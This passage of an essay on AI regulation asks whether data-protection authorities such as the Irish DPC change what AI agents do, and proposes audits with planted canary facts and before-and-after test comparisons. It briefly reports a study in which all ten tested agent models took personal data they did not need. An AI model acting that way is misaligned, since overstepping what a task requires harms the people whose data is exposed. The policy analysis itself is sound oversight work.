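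Enforcement may also take longer than the model stays in use. The Garante decided on its fine almost two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the Rome court annulled it about sixteen months later. By then OpenAI had replaced the original model several times, so an order to delete it would have had little practical effect. The FTC's orders are better designed for this problem because they cover whatever the company built from the unlawful data. A similar European order could cover a model's successors if the developer had trained them on the same dataset. It couldn't reach copies that other people had downloaded.

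### Does pressure before launch change behaviour?

On one reading of this record, authorities influence what goes into a model, what companies tell people and when a product launches, but hardly ever what the system then does. The cases in the table mostly fit this reading. Authorities have had more effect on narrower systems that make decisions about people. The Dutch benefits office removed nationality from its risk model, the Italian authority ordered Foodinho to change how it managed its riders, and Uber stopped suspending drivers without human review. In such systems an authority can point to a specific indicator or a missing human reviewer, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that makes an agent open the wrong file.

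Alternatively, the visible cases may be a misleading sample. If the DPC persuades a company to redesign a product before launch, there is no scandal, complaint or fine, so the public mostly hears about cases where early pressure failed or came too late. The private-message commitments support this reading, because the companies abandoned real plans and the public would probably not have known if the DPC had not issued a statement.

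I find the second reading persuasive about training data, where influence over inputs is also influence over outputs, since a model cannot memorise an email that was not in its training data. I find it much less persuasive about the behaviour of agents. The improvements the DPC reports from its supervision are largely of the same kinds as those in the public cases, with transparency the most common subject. Zhang and colleagues also found that all ten models tested took data they did not need, including models from OpenAI and Meta, two companies the DPC had supervised. That is only modest evidence, because the researchers tested models in an environment they had built, while the DPC advises companies on particular products before launch.

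Authorities could settle much of this with records they already have. The DPC has read thousands of pages of companies' plans and risk assessments. It could take a random sample of about 30 of the 180 products, remove the names, and publish what each company first proposed, what the DPC recommended and what went on sale. The second reading would become much more plausible if several companies had narrowed an agent's permissions or added an approval step, and much less plausible if nearly all of them had rewritten a notice. The sample would need to be random because the DPC would naturally prefer to publish its successes.

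An authority could also test the promise about private messages. It could set up email accounts, connect agents to them and plant invented facts, such as a telephone number for a person who does not exist, then check whether the company's next model reproduces them. Each fact would have to appear many times, because models rarely memorise something they have seen once. Makhlouf and colleagues found a rate of 27% for the most repeated addresses. At that rate, and if the results were independent, 20 planted facts would give the authority a better than 99% chance of catching a company that had broken its promise. The chance would be lower if the company removed duplicates before training, so a clean result would be some evidence, but not proof, that the company had kept its promise.

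To measure changes in behaviour, an authority could run the same tasks on the version of an agent that a company first submitted and the version it released after supervision, and count how often each took data it did not need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 30% to 25%, it would need about 1,250 test cases for each version, roughly as many as Zhang and colleagues used. Companies also improve their agents for their own reasons, so the authority would also need to run the tests on similar products it had not supervised. If the supervised agents improved no more than the others, the DPC's conversations with companies would have had little effect on what agents do with people's data.
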